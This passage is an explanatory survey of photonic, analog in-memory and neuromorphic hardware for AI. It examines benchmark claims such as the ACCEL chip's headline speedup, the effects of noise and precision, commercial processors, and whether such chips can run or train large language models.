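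By 2024 MLPerf had 1,841 energy results from 60 systems, but only 12 were for training. A baseline can go out of date quickly. In tests of the language models GPT-J and Llama 2, the best efficiency improved more than a hundredfold in about a year as companies optimised both software and hardware.

NeuroBench is a newer benchmark for neuromorphic computing, which borrows methods from nervous systems. About a hundred researchers from universities and companies developed it, and it has two tracks (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, *NeuroBench*, 2023). The system track measures the speed and efficiency of real hardware. The algorithm track tests programs on four tasks: learning new categories from a few examples, computer vision, decoding movement from brain signals and forecasting a chaotic system. It records accuracy, memory use and the number of operations, and researchers can run it on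 any computer.

Results from the algorithm track are easy to misread as energy savings. One of its measures counts only operations in which neither number is zero. If nine-tenths of the operations involve a zero, a chip that can skip them performs only a tenth of the operations, but a GPU that can't skip them still performs them all. Yik and colleagues warn that these counts do not directly correspond to the energy or speed of a finished device.

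### The ACCEL chip

In *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, published in Nature in October 2023, Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues (2023) describe ACCEL, an image-classifying chip they built at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Headlines soon described it as a Chinese chip 3,000 times faster than Nvidia's. Laser light carries an image through two etched glass plates, which redirect the light into a pattern that helps distinguish the categories. A grid of 32 by 32 detectors turns the pattern into electric currents. For each category, switches add some currents and subtract the others, and the chip picks the category with the highest total. Because the chip only has to find the largest of a few voltages, it needs no analog-to-digital converter (ADC).

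The headlines about ACCEL were based on a test of sorting pictures into three categories: sorrel horses, ambulances and wardrobes. ACCEL got 82.0% right, compared with 85.3% for LeNet-5, a small digital network, and about 33% for random guessing.

Chen and colleagues then compared ACCEL with digital networks of equal accuracy running on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The A100 took 0.26 milliseconds and 18.5 millijoules per image. ACCEL took 72 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and 4.38 nanojoules, which makes it about 3,600 times faster and 4.2 million times more energy-efficient. These were measurements on working hardware, but the A100 received one image at a time and had almost nothing to compute. By the paper's estimate, a LeNet network of this accuracy needs 21.7 million operations. At its advertised 156 trillion operations per second, the A100 could finish those in about 0.14 microseconds,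 or 0.05% of the time it took. The rest was presumably overhead, such as starting the program and moving data, which a larger batch would have spread over many images.

The paper's justification for the choice is that a self-driving car cannot wait to collect a batch of images. This is reasonable, but even processing images one at a time, the A100 could handle about 3,800 per second, far more than an ordinary camera records.

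The energy comparison also omits the device that put the test images into the laser beam. ACCEL's 4.4 nanojoules cover only the laser (3.4), the control circuits (0.6) and the memory (0.4). In practice, ACCEL might need neither the laser nor the omitted device, because it could use light directly from the scene. In a separate test lit by a phone's flashlight, it recognised a vehicle's direction of movement with 85% accuracy.

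ACCEL's reported efficiency of 74,800 TOPS/W is based on a count of 328 million operations per image, more than 99% of which happen as light passes through the optics. When Chen and colleagues instead counted the operations that LeNet needs for the same accuracy, the efficiency fell to 4,950 TOPS/W and the speed fell from about 4,550 trillion to 301 trillion operations per second.

News reports mixed these measures together. Zuhair's *Chinese Research Paper For "ACCEL" Analog AI Chip Claims 3000x Speedup* applied the factor of 3,000 to AI performance in general. A press report reposted by Tsinghua University linked "3,000 times faster" to ACCEL's operations per second, although the factor comes from the time per image. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese scientists develop super-efficient all-analog photoelectronic chip* (2023) mentioned image classification, but not that the test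 had three categories or that the GPU processed images one at a time. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* (2023) also first gave a factor of 3,000, according to a reader who quoted the original wording. Its corrected factor of 3.7 compares ACCEL's higher operation count with the A100's advertised peak of 1,248 trillion operations per second. With the LeNet count, ACCEL would reach only about a quarter of that peak.

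The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made ACCEL's electronic part with a 180-nanometre process, far behind the leading edge. But ACCEL is not a substitute for the A100, which can run many kinds of network, because ACCEL's etched plates are fixed and its electronic part can store only 16,384 one-bit weights.

### Comparisons on more equal terms

Published figures often favour analog and photonic devices by a wide margin. In *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware*, Natalino, Li and colleagues (2024) found that some devices were reported to be 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as GPUs. They cautioned that several of these values came from small or partial prototypes, or from projections. More recent papers that include converters, lasers and memory find much smaller advantages, and sometimes none.

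*Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) compares digital and analog electronic designs that both use 32-by-32 arrays. The analog design uses less energy for the computation itself, but its converters make its total energy per operation higher. The array size affects this comparison because a larger array would spread the conversion energy over more multiply-accumulate operations.

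Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues modelled three common photonic designs, including their lasers, amplifiers and converters. They estimate that the designs would reach at most 15, 10 and 0.4 TOPS/W, and they call these estimates optimistic but realistic. They list 9.76 TOPS/W for an analog electronic chip that IBM has built and 0.81 TOPS/W for a photonic processor from the American company Lightmatter. The best photonic design would be about 1.5 times as efficient as the IBM chip. The model leaves out external memory, and the comparison does not include a GPU.

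Zhu and colleagues include GPUs in their comparison, and their simulation counts memory traffic. Two of the three photonic designs they tested lose much of their efficiency to converters, data movement and control. The third uses less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200, a GPU of the recent Blackwell generation. This is the most favourable of the system-level results for photonics, but the team developed both the simulator and the winning design. The test covered single operations of about 2 million MACs each, whereas a 70-billion-weight language model needs roughly 70 billion MACs for every token.

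## Can chips that compute with light run large AI models?

Photonic chips can multiply matrices with light, and several have run small neural networks. Running a large language model is much harder, because its weights do not fit on a photonic chip and many steps of the calculation still need electronics.

### How light multiplies a vector by a matrix

In the simplest designs, the brightness of a beam represents a number. Suppose a chip must calculate 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25. A DAC turns the inputs, 0.5 and 0.8, into voltages. Each voltage controls a modulator, which dims a laser beam to 50% or 80% of its full brightness. The beams then pass through two adjustable elements that represent the weights. One lets through 60% of the light and the other 25%, which leaves beams at 30% and 20% of full brightness. Both reach the same photodetector, which produces a current proportional to the total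 light, here 50% of one full beam. An ADC turns the current back into a number, 0.5. To multiply by a whole matrix, the chip splits each input beam among many rows of weights and gives each row its own detector.

An AI model's weights are often negative, which brightness alone cannot represent. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, solve this by subtracting the light that passes through a reference row.

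Designers often use one of two weighting elements. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam into two paths, delays the light in one, and rejoins them. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of two exits. A mesh of interferometers can represent any matrix, but an N-by-N matrix takes about N × N of them, and a digital processor first has to work out their settings. A ring resonator is a tiny loop that draws off light of one wavelength from a neighbouring channel. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that rings take up much less space than interferometers and can handle many wavelengths at once, but are sensitive to temperature changes.

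Another method, homodyne detection, encodes both the input x and the weight w in light waves. Where the two waves meet, one detector receives their sum and another their difference. Detectors respond to the square of a wave's height, so subtracting one current from the other gives a result proportional to the product:

(x + w)<sup>2</sup> − (x − w)<sup>2</sup> = 4xw

A slow detector can add up many such products that arrive one after another. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reduces the number of modulators needed. A grid of 256 by 256 detector units needs 512 modulators, one for each row and column, instead of 65,536, one for each weight.

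### Speed and precision

The multiplication happens as light crosses the chip, which takes a small fraction of a billionth of a second. Meyer and colleagues point out that large electronic arrays lose time charging their wires, whereas the size of an optical array hardly affects its delay. Modulators can change a beam more than 100 billion times a second, and beams of different wavelengths can pass through the same chip at once.

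Precision is harder to achieve. A digital chip still reads a slightly wrong voltage as the correct 0 or 1, but in an analog chip every disturbance changes the answer. *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation* (López-March, Macho-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) identifies three main sources of noise: fluctuations in the laser's brightness, the random arrival of individual photons, and heat in the detector's electronics. Where the random arrival of photons dominates, halving the relative error takes four times as much light.

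Running the chip faster usually makes it less precise. Zhou and colleagues convert the typical error σ, as a fraction of the signal's range, into bits:

B = log<sub>2</sub>(1/σ) + 1

At 10 million values per second, their errors were about 0.4%, or 9 bits of precision. At 128 billion values per second, the error was 10%, or 4.3 bits. After the team corrected the signals in advance for known distortions, the finished sums at the higher speed were off by 4.0%, or about 6 bits. Earlier systems running at more than 10 billion values per second had reached only 3 to 5 bits. The chip in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) identified iris species from flower measurements with 93.3% accuracy at up to 30 billion values per second on each of four channels, but only 83.3% at 60 billion.

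Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors but takes more time. On Meyer and colleagues' chip, the error was 19.4% for a single measurement and 10.9% for an average of four. More averaging could not bring it below about 3%, mostly because the chip did not set its weights exactly.

Such systematic errors matter more for large models. When a matrix is too big for the chip, the system splits the calculation into pieces and adds up the results. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, but systematic errors can accumulate. An input of 4,096 numbers takes 456 pieces on a chip with nine inputs, like that of Meyer and colleagues, and 32 on a chip with 128. Developers can also add noise during training to make a network more tolerant. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that this was the most effective of several remedies,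 but only when the training noise matched the hardware's noise, which can drift with temperature.

### Size, memory and nonlinear functions

Optical components are micrometres to millimetres across, far larger than transistors. Lightmatter used about a million of them, or about 15 per weight, in a processor whose four arrays hold 65,536 weights in total. A 70-billion-weight model has more than a million times as many weights, so a processor of this size would have to keep loading new weights to run it.

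Those weights have to come from electronic memory, because there is no practical optical equivalent of DRAM. Some photonic chips store weights in phase-change materials, which keep their optical properties without power, but Liu and colleagues list slow switching and limited endurance as unsolved problems. Reloading weights can also take much longer than computing with them. Meyer and colleagues' system needs 62 milliseconds to change the weights in its 9-by-3 array, long enough to process about 62 million sets of inputs. The delay comes mainly from the control electronics, so better engineering could shorten it.

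A chip designed to keep its weights in place for many inputs is also poorly suited to the attention step in transformers, which compares tokens with one another. Most of a transformer's arithmetic multiplies inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text.

Neural networks also need nonlinear functions between matrix multiplications, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without them, many layers can do no more than a single layer. Light rarely behaves nonlinearly in ordinary materials, so most photonic systems use electronics for these functions after each layer. There are small-scale exceptions. Penn Engineering describes a chip that performs nonlinear functions with light, and MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* reports on a 2024 processor that does all the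 key steps of a small neural network on one chip.

### What photonic processors have run

Two companies described large photonic processors in Nature in April 2025. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the company's processor ran ResNet, which classifies images, BERT, a language model, and a program that plays Atari games, all without retraining. BERT analyses text but does not hold conversations. The announcement does not give the size of Lightmatter's version, but Google's original 2018 versions had 110 million and 340 million weights. On small pictures in ten categories, ResNet reached 97.8% of the accuracy it has with 32-bit digital numbers.

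Lightmatter achieved this partly through its number format. Each block of numbers shares one scale factor, set by the largest value in the block, so the analog hardware only has to represent a limited range. The processor also amplifies each result before the ADC reads it, then divides the ADC's output by the same factor. Eightfold amplification recovers about three bits of detail that the ADC would otherwise miss, but it risks cutting off the largest results.

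The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second (TOPS) using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 TOPS/W. Lightmatter calls this efficiency comparable to that of existing electronic systems. Meyer and colleagues give 5.65 TOPS/W for Nvidia's H200, a GPU from 2024, but that is an advertised peak for 8-bit numbers with half of the weights skipped. Without skipping, and with 16-bit numbers like Lightmatter's, the H200 would reach about 1.4 TOPS/W. Lightmatter's claim is therefore reasonable for 16-bit work, but its processor was less efficient than a GPU already on sale.

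The other processor is PACE, from the company Lightelligence. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip, which has more than 16,000 photonic components and multiplies by a 64-by-64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds, with an average precision of 7.61 bits. The team used it for Ising problems, in which a computer searches for the best combination of many linked yes-or-no choices. The chip feeds each result back in as the next input, so a short delay speeds up the whole search, and some noise helps the search escape from poor solutions. Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, report that PACE solved such problems about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs. This is weak evidence about its performance on language models, which need much larger matrices and tolerate noise less well.

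Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids most conversions between analog and digital signals. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow et al., 2025) describes a system that uses 16 tiny lamps to represent the inputs. A lens spreads the light of each lamp along one row of a panel whose pixels represent the weights, and 16 detectors each collect the light from one column. Analog circuits then apply a nonlinear function and send the result back to the lamps. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds. After about nine rounds the values settle, and the system converts them to digital form.

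The machine holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing slightly more accurately than a simple digital network of the same size, but an ordinary computer first reduced each picture from 784 numbers to 16. In the smaller version, that step took 12,544 weights, far more than the optical part held. The machine did not run a language model. Kalinin and colleagues project that a version with 100 million weights would reach 500 TOPS/W, more than 100 times the efficiency of current GPUs. That version would hold about 390,000 times as many weights at once as the existing machine. It would also need models that repeat one calculation until the answer settles, which most of today's language models do not do.

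In *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a photonic chip to help run a text-generating transformer with 25.8 million weights. The chip did only the matrix multiplications in the attention step, at 5-bit precision, and a digital processor did the rest. The text stayed on topic but contained grammatical and factual errors, which the team attributes to the model's small size and limited training. The chip controls light with tiny heaters, so it accepted only 12,500 values per second.

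*Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim. The chip has a 256 by 256 grid of homodyne units, of which 256 by 100 reached 6-bit precision. The paper reports a throughput of 1,000 to 6,000 TOPS, an efficiency of 330 TOPS/W, and accurate text from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights.

The chip probably did not do 1,000 trillion useful operations in any one second, because sending different data to 256 rows and 100 columns takes 356 modulators and the system had 64. *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (2026), the abstract of a July talk by the start-up Opticore about the same kind of chip, refers to "total potential throughput". It also says only that Qwen models were used to benchmark the chip's accuracy, which is a weaker claim than running the whole model in light.

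| System | Optical array | Precision | Tasks | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter (2025) | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit numbers with shared scale factors | Images, text, Atari games | BERT, size not stated |
| PACE (2025) | 64 × 64 | 7.6 bits | Ising problems | None |
| Microsoft (2025) | 16 × 16 | 9 bits | Small images, curve fitting, optimisation | None |
| Meyer and colleagues (2026) | 9 × 3 | 11–19% error | Small images | None |
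| Ning and colleagues (2026) | Units that each add four products | 5 bits | Images, brain scans, text | 25.8 million weights, attention step only |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | 256 × 256 | 6–7 bits | Text | 0.5 billion weights, as a benchmark |

### Moving data with light

An optical interconnect carries data between chips or machines without doing any arithmetic. A transmitter turns bits into pulses of light, and a receiver turns the pulses back into bits. GPU clusters already use these links on a large scale, because electrical signals fade quickly over distance at high data rates. Newer designs place the optical parts in the same package as the processor.

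Companies that set out to compute with light have found their nearest market in moving data with it, according to Patel and Singh. Lightmatter presented Passage, its optical interconnect, in 2022. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that the company reached a valuation of $4.4 billion in 2024 and showed four racks of production hardware in 2025. One Passage product can carry 114 terabits per second in total, about as much as seven of the newest HBM stacks deliver.

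Optical interconnects are an easier product than optical processors. The receiver only has to tell a few signal levels apart, so noise that would spoil an analog multiplication usually does no harm. The link needs no nonlinear functions or optical memory, and customers can keep their GPUs and software. The potential saving may also be larger. Lightmatter writes that moving data would still limit efficiency even if computation used almost no energy, and when introducing its own photonic processor, it says that today's problem is connecting millions of chips.

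Optical arithmetic could still succeed. The shift could even help it, because spending on interconnects funds lasers, modulators and packaging that optical processors also need. *LightIN* describes a chip that can both switch data and multiply small matrices, although it uses 1.875 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, about six times the figure given earlier for a 16-bit digital multiply-accumulate. For now, however, the main commercial use of photonics in AI is to make GPU clusters larger and more efficient, which reinforces the hardware that governments already control.

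### Will optical accelerators reach data centres?

Those who expect optical accelerators in data centres can point to three trends. Lightmatter argues that the move to 4-bit numbers favours photonics, because extra precision is hard to achieve with light. Larger arrays also help, because each converter serves more multiplications. Patel and Singh cite a study of transformers on optical hardware in which most of the energy benefit appeared at large model and batch sizes. Physics World reports that both companies that described their processors in Nature used standard CMOS manufacturing, which should make it easier to increase production.

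Sceptics can answer that GPUs also benefit from 4-bit numbers and large batches, so photonic chips have to beat GPUs under those same conditions. Even optimistic designs may not beat them by much. Ning and colleagues project that a version of their chip with fast modulators would reach 9.52 TOPS/W with fixed weights and 4.60 when both matrices change, as in attention. These figures are close to the H200's advertised peak efficiency, and converters and amplifiers account for most of the photonic chip's power use. Meyer and colleagues' small prototype achieved much less, about 0.022 TOPS/W based on an estimated power draw. They expect a 32-by-32 array with four wavelengths to perform 8.2 trillion operations per second, so matching the H200's advertised peak speed would take more than 480 such arrays.

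If a complete system came close to the 330 TOPS/W that Zhou and colleagues report, the sceptics would be wrong about the energy efficiency of optical arithmetic, but memory would remain a constraint. If all 64 of the system's modulators ran at 120 billion values per second and each value took one byte, they would need 7.7 terabytes of data per second. Unless the system could reuse data from on-chip memory, supplying that much would take nearly the full output of four of the newest HBM stacks.

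The most plausible early use of optical chips is prefill, because it uses each weight many times. They help much less with single-user decode, where memory is the bottleneck.

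## Can analog and in-memory chips run or train large AI models?

Photonic processors still have to fetch their weights from electronic memory. Analog in-memory chips instead store each weight in a memory cell that also does the multiplication. This design is meant to reduce the energy spent fetching weights, which is the largest use of energy in single-user decode. IBM has run small neural networks on such chips, including a transformer with 7.1 million weights. For language models with billions of weights, the evidence so far comes from simulations, and analog training has only worked at a far smaller scale.

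### How a crossbar multiplies

The basic circuit is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents a weight, and the voltage on each row represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so it represents the input times the weight. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a column wire add up, so the total represents the sum of those products.

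Here is an example with two inputs and four weights, with conductances in microsiemens:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 | 20 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 30 | 5 |

Column 1: 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 microamperes

Column 2: 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 microamperes

All four MACs happen at once, and a crossbar of 256 by 256 cells would do 65,536 in the same step. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other.

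Several kinds of memory cell can be set to any of a range of conductances and stay there without power. Phase-change cells contain a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when disordered, and pulses of heat can leave it partly in each state. Resistive cells grow or break a thin conducting thread. Flash cells trap electric charge that controls how well a transistor conducts.

### Where the errors come from

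If the cell that should have a conductance of 30 ends up at 27, column 1 delivers 4.7 microamperes, which is 6% too low. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) reports that such programming errors are the largest source of noise in IBM's 64-core phase-change chip, even though the chip measures and readjusts each cell several times.

A cell's conductance doesn't stay at its programmed value. In phase-change cells, it falls over time, varies with temperature and fluctuates slightly from one reading to the next. The wires also have resistance, so cells far from the voltage source receive less than the intended voltage, which limits how large a crossbar can be.

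An ADC at the end of each column turns the current into a number. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights can take about 20 bits, but Büchel and colleagues assume 8-bit ADCs. More precise ADCs would use far more power. A taller crossbar needs fewer conversions per MAC but has larger voltage losses. Designers can also split a weight across several low-precision cells, as in Peking University's resistive-memory equation solver, but this requires more cells and more conversions.

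Researchers disagree about which of these problems matters most. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) treats the converters as a secondary problem for chips like IBM's, and treats variation between cells and the small number of weights that fit on a chip as the main limits.

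### What analog chips have run

IBM has described two large phase-change chips, both in 2023 and both with 14-nanometre transistors. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes one with 34 arrays. The researchers spread the 45 million weights of a speech-transcription network over more than 140 million cells on five of these chips. The chip has no digital processors of its own, so other hardware did part of the computation.

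The second chip added digital circuits and a communication network between its 64 cores. Each core is a crossbar of 256 by 256 weights with 256 ADCs, according to *Deep neural network inference with a 64-core in-memory compute chip*. Katti and colleagues list the chip's efficiency as 9.76 TOPS/W in a fast, low-precision mode and 2.48 in a slower, more precise one. They give 5.65 for Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, but that figure assumes skipped weights, as the H200's advertised peak does. Without skipping, it would be about 2.8, so the analog chip was about 3.5 times as efficient in its low-precision mode and slightly less efficient in its more precise mode.

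IBM's largest transformer on real analog hardware is ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Its 12 layers share the same 7.1 million weights, so they fit on one chip, using 28.3 million cells. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports that average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% lower than the digital version's. Drift lowered accuracy by roughly another 5% over 30 days, but recalibration reduced that loss to less than 1%.

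These chips hold far too few weights for a modern language model. A joint IBM and Micron project has made the most progress on this problem. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a 14-nanometre logic chip to 3D NAND flash, the stacked memory used in solid-state drives. The flash stores each weight at one of 16 conductance levels. Analog-to-digital converters let each column's current fill a tiny capacitor and count how often it fills. An added circuit makes the count more accurate by carrying leftover charge from one part of the calculation to the next. With all errors included, the results were about as precise as those of a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights.

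The table is based on Narayanan and colleagues' comparison with earlier designs. Its efficiency figures cover the memory arrays and their immediate circuits, not a complete server.

| Chip | Memory cells | Weights stored | Weights per mm² | TOPS/W | Test and loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech chip (2023) | Phase-change | 8.5 million | 66,000 | 20 | Speech, 0.9% |
| IBM 64-core chip (2023) | Phase-change | 4 million | 28,000 | 9.76 | Images, 0.86% |
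| Resistive-memory chip (2025) | Resistive | 64,000 | 3,900 | 20.7 | Handwritten digits, 1.6% |
| Mythic chip (2022) | Flash | 76 million | 410,000 | 5.2 | Body poses, not stated |
| IBM and Micron (2026) | Stacked flash | 24 million | 4.8 million | 4.2 | Images, 0.43% and 3.23% |
| Digital SRAM chip (2026) | SRAM | 128,000 | 137,000 | 62.8 | Not stated |

The stacked-flash chip holds more than 70 times as many weights per square millimetre as either phase-change chip. Its accuracy fell by 0.43 percentage points when sorting pictures into ten categories and by 3.23 points with a hundred categories, so harder tasks may suffer more. The team tested 48 layers of cells, but each array can use only one at a time. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their weights for each token. Büchel and colleagues cite a projection that a future system with stacked analog memory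 could run such models with up to a thousand times the energy efficiency of GPUs.

### When keeping the weights in place saves energy

The stacked-flash chip's 4.2 TOPS/W is equivalent to about 0.48 picojoules per MAC, including access to the weight. A GPU has to fetch the weight from DRAM first. At 5 picojoules per bit, a 4-bit weight takes 20 picojoules to fetch, and the MAC itself takes about 0.3. If the GPU serves several users at once, they share the cost of the fetch:

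| Users served together | GPU, picojoules per MAC | Advantage of the flash chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 42-fold |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.8-fold |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.05-fold |

This comparison is rough because it omits the energy a GPU uses to move numbers within the chip and the energy an analog system would need for attention and for communication between chips. It still shows that analog memory is most promising where few users share a model, for example on a phone or in a service that must answer very quickly. A large cloud provider can get much of the same saving by processing many requests together.

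Katti and colleagues likewise expect these chips to be used first in robots, sensors and other low-power devices. They think data centres are unlikely to install them beside GPUs soon, because the hardware and software are immature and cannot process large batches.

### Digital in-memory chips and commercial products

Digital in-memory chips place small digital multipliers and adders beside the memory cells, so they avoid analog noise and need no ADCs. They usually use SRAM, the fast memory found on every processor, which typically takes six transistors per bit. The SRAM design in Narayanan and colleagues' table is about 15 times as efficient as the stacked-flash chip and uses 8-bit weights, but it fits only about one thirty-fifth as many weights into the same area. Its efficiency figure also omits the energy used to load new weights, and a large model would need to load them constantly unless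 it was spread over many chips. Denser SRAM is unlikely to solve this soon because, as Büchel and colleagues note, SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking.

DRAM is much denser, and Samsung and SK hynix have built versions with small processors next to the memory banks. But factories optimise DRAM for storage, which makes logic circuits on the same chip slow and bulky. Buyers of such memory would also depend on the companies that dominate HBM.

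The start-up Mythic's flash chip stores the most weights of any chip in the table, but it takes 9.6 microseconds per step, compared with 0.36 for IBM and Micron's. Mythic ran out of money in 2022 and later found new investors.

EnCharge, a spin-off from Princeton University, computes with charge on capacitors instead of current through resistive cells. A capacitor's value depends mainly on the shape of its metal parts, which factories can control precisely. EnCharge announced its EN100 chip in 2025, claiming more than 200 trillion operations per second (TOPS) at 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS per watt. But the product keeps large models in ordinary DRAM, so it still has to move their weights out of memory.

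d-Matrix uses digital in-memory computing. Its Corsair card has 2 gigabytes of SRAM, so a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight would fill 18 cards. The company claims that a rack of its servers can generate 30,000 tokens per second with a Llama model of that size. Of the three companies, d-Matrix has the product closest to a data-centre accelerator, and it is a digital CMOS chip.

### Language models that tolerate analog noise

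Büchel and colleagues tested whether language models could tolerate analog errors. They simulated running two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion weights and Meta's Llama-3.2 with about 1 billion, using noise measured on IBM's 64-core chip. The simulated chip did only the multiplications by fixed weights, and digital circuits did the rest, including attention, at 16-bit precision.

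To adapt a model, the team first had it generate 20 billion tokens of text. It then trained a copy to reproduce the original's predictions while the software added random errors to the copy's weights. The team also repeatedly reduced the largest weights, which let the other weights use more of the available conductance range and made them larger relative to the noise.

| Model and test | Original, digital | Original, analog noise | Adapted, analog noise |
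|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average of nine tests | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, school mathematics | 79.9% | 58.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average of nine tests | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics | 45.8% | 22.6% | 30.8% |

Adaptation recovered about half of the average loss, but mathematics remained the weak point, probably because one wrong step can spoil a whole solution. The adapted Phi-3-mini scored 66.6% when the team ran it with 4-bit weights and no analog noise. Analog hardware would therefore be about as accurate as the 4-bit digital hardware already available, so any advantage would have to come from speed and energy use.

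Noise may also weaken a model's safety training. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests on digital hardware and 73% with analog noise, while the adapted version refused 81% with noise. The evidence is weak, since results varied considerably between runs and the original Llama model showed no decline.

Larger models have received less attention. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier work on language models covered only those with 1 to 3 billion weights. Some simulations have used models with 8 billion. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), a Llama model of that size scored 76.2% on a common-sense test with simulated phase-change noise and 78.9% without it. The loss is small, but the test requires less step-by-step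 reasoning than mathematics does.

Text diffusion models might tolerate more noise than ordinary language models. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found that they lose accuracy more gradually when their weights contain analog errors. The main reason is that they can delay uncertain choices until more of the passage is clear.

It is also unclear whether one adapted model would work on every chip. Büchel and colleagues aim to make models tolerant enough that a manufacturer could load the same one onto many chips. Ulmann and colleagues argue that a network needs at least some fine-tuning on the chip that will run it, and perhaps again as the chip's cells drift. This fine-tuning would add a cost for every chip sold that digital chips don't have.

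### Why training is harder

Training requires the same multiplications as inference, plus a backward pass to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and then a small change to every weight. A crossbar can do the backward multiplication if the chip applies voltages to the columns and reads the rows. But errors in the cells distort the calculated corrections. Digital circuits can avoid this distortion, but they need converters between every pair of layers.

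Changing the weights is harder still. A typical correction is much smaller than the gap between adjacent levels in a 16-level cell, so the cell can't record it. Many cells also change conductance more after an upward pulse than after a downward one, so corrections that should cancel out instead push the weight in one direction. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) proves that the standard training method cannot fully converge on such cells, but that a modified method can, by collecting corrections in a second array before transferring them to the main one.

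Cells also wear out with repeated writing. A training run on 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 16 million, changes every weight about 940,000 times. Flash memory typically lasts for between a thousand and a hundred thousand erasures, and IBM and Micron's chip must erase a whole block before reprogramming its cells one by one. Resistive cells have limited endurance too, and frequent writing uses energy and time that the chip was supposed to save.

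In one of the best-known experiments, IBM researchers in 2018 trained networks with up to 204,900 weights on a mixture of real phase-change cells and simulated circuits. Capacitors stored small corrections to the weights and periodically transferred them to the phase-change cells. The networks were as accurate as digitally trained ones on handwritten digits and small images. A language model with 70 billion weights has about 340,000 times as many as the largest of these networks.

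More recent work on language models avoids training most of the weights. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, kept the main weights fixed in two Llama models, the larger of which has 8 billion weights, and trained only small added matrices. Their method saves up tiny corrections until they are large enough to program into a cell. This improved results in simulation, but it only adjusts an already trained model.

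Ulmann and colleagues describe a more radical option, equilibrium propagation, which needs no separate backward calculation. The circuit first settles freely for a given input, then settles again while a weak signal pushes its outputs towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the two states at its own cell. Because the same imperfect circuit produces both states, the method tolerates device errors well. But it only works for networks that settle into an equilibrium, which ordinary transformers do not do.

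For now, even running a model on analog chips would depend on GPUs, which are used to adapt the model to analog noise first. IBM's researchers used 96 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about 230 hours to adapt Phi-3-mini.

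## Can brain-inspired chips, living neurons or DNA compute for AI?

Brains keep memory and computation in the same place, and most of their cells are inactive at any moment. Neuromorphic chips copy one or both of these features, and some have run language models with up to 8 billion weights. Some researchers compute with living nerve cells or DNA, but both are far too slow for such models.

### How a spiking neuron works

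The units of a spiking neural network exchange brief pulses, called spikes, instead of numbers. Each unit keeps a running total V, its membrane potential, named after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At every time step t, the unit adds the weights of the inputs that have just spiked:

V(t) = V(t − 1) + w<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub>(t) + w<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub>(t) + …

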